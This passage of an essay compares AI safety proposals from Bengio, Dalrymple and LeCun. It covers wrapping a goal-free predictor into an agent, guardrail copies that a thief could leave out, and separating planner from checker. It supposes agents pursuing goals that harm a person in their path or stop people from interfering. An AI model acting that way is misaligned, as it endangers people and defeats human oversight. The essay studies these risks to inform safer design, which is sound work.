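This fits the definition of an agent's policy. The predictor answers each question honestly and has no goal of its own, but the whole system pursues g for as long as the program runs. If someone connected it to the robot arm with the hot tea and asked only for the fastest way to get the cup to the tray, it would move the cup straight into the hand in its path. With a harder goal, the action most likely to succeed might be one that stops people from interfering.

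Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, on purpose or by accident, and that asking it for plans could bring back the dangers of instrumental goals. They propose having a second copy judge whether each question or answer is too risky. That should work when customers use the model over the internet. Someone who stole the model could leave the second copy out, so Bengio and colleagues also call for security, laws and treaties. LawZero's safety case covers only goals that arise inside the predictor.

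I think the proposal is still useful despite this objection, but only as a defence against losing control by accident. In an ordinary agent, training may produce goals that nobody chose and nobody can see. With Scientist AI, somebody has to write the loop, and other people can read it, limit what it connects to and switch it off, which would make such accidents much less likely. The proposal would do little to prevent misuse and might make it worse, because an honest and very capable predictor would be just as useful to someone designing a weapon.

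Predictions can also change the world without any loop. If a trusted AI announced that a bank would probably fail, customers might withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Bengio and colleagues would ask the system what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer, so it could not choose between self-fulfilling prophecies. Somebody then has to decide whether to publish the answer, and Bengio and colleagues would also use the second copy to help make that decision.

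### Safe for whom?

All these checks need a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that harm is hard to define even for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it. You could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then you would need a reliable way to tell what it believes. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

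Specifying one kind of harm at a time is much easier than specifying all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that make DNA to order but provably can't make certain pathogens, which would be valuable even if the rest of their programme failed. At the other extreme, *AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026) argues that a guardrail has to model people's social lives as well as the physical world, because much of the unforeseen damage will be social. Worden wants engineers to build this model from ordinary software or explicit symbols, as Marcus would, because he thinks nobody can predict how a large neural network will behave outside its tests. Nobody has come close to writing down the social world in that form, though he may be right that a guardrail against every kind of harm would need such a model.

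Bengio and colleagues would deal with disagreement over a safety rule by considering every plausible reading of it and blocking any action that breaks one of them. This is sensible when the action could kill people and there is time to ask someone. If applied to every action, it would stop an agent from doing much useful work. For example, an accurate report that a company's product is dangerous hurts its shareholders, so some readings of a rule against causing harm would forbid it. Someone would have to decide which readings count, which is a political decision that no world model can make.

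### What caution would mean

Neither proposal treats a world model as dangerous by itself. The disagreement with LeCun is about what people should be allowed to combine it with.

Bengio and colleagues worry most about systems that combine broad intelligence, goals and extensive power to act. They would build a broad predictor without goals, and would also accept many narrow agents, such as one that drives a car and knows little else, preferably with a guardrail. They would rather nobody built a general agent smarter than people before learning how to control it. If someone does, they want an independent guardrail to approve its actions. Dalrymple and colleagues would judge a system by the evidence that it is safe. Above some level of risk, its developers would have to provide a numerical safety guarantee, and the public should help decide what number is acceptable. LeCun would combine prediction,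 goals and power to act in one machine, rely on its built-in cost functions for safety, and fix problems as the machines gradually improved.

For now these positions have a lot in common, and supporters of all of them would accept a robot arm that can only move cups around a laboratory. They would disagree about giving a machine like LeCun's a much broader model of the world, open-ended goals and an internet connection. In that case, a cautious developer would keep the planner and the checker separate, and would train the planner without access to the checker's verdicts. The developer would leave permission to send money, publish software or change other people's computers until last, grant it one kind of action at a time, and require a person to approve any irreversible action that the checker marked as uncertain.
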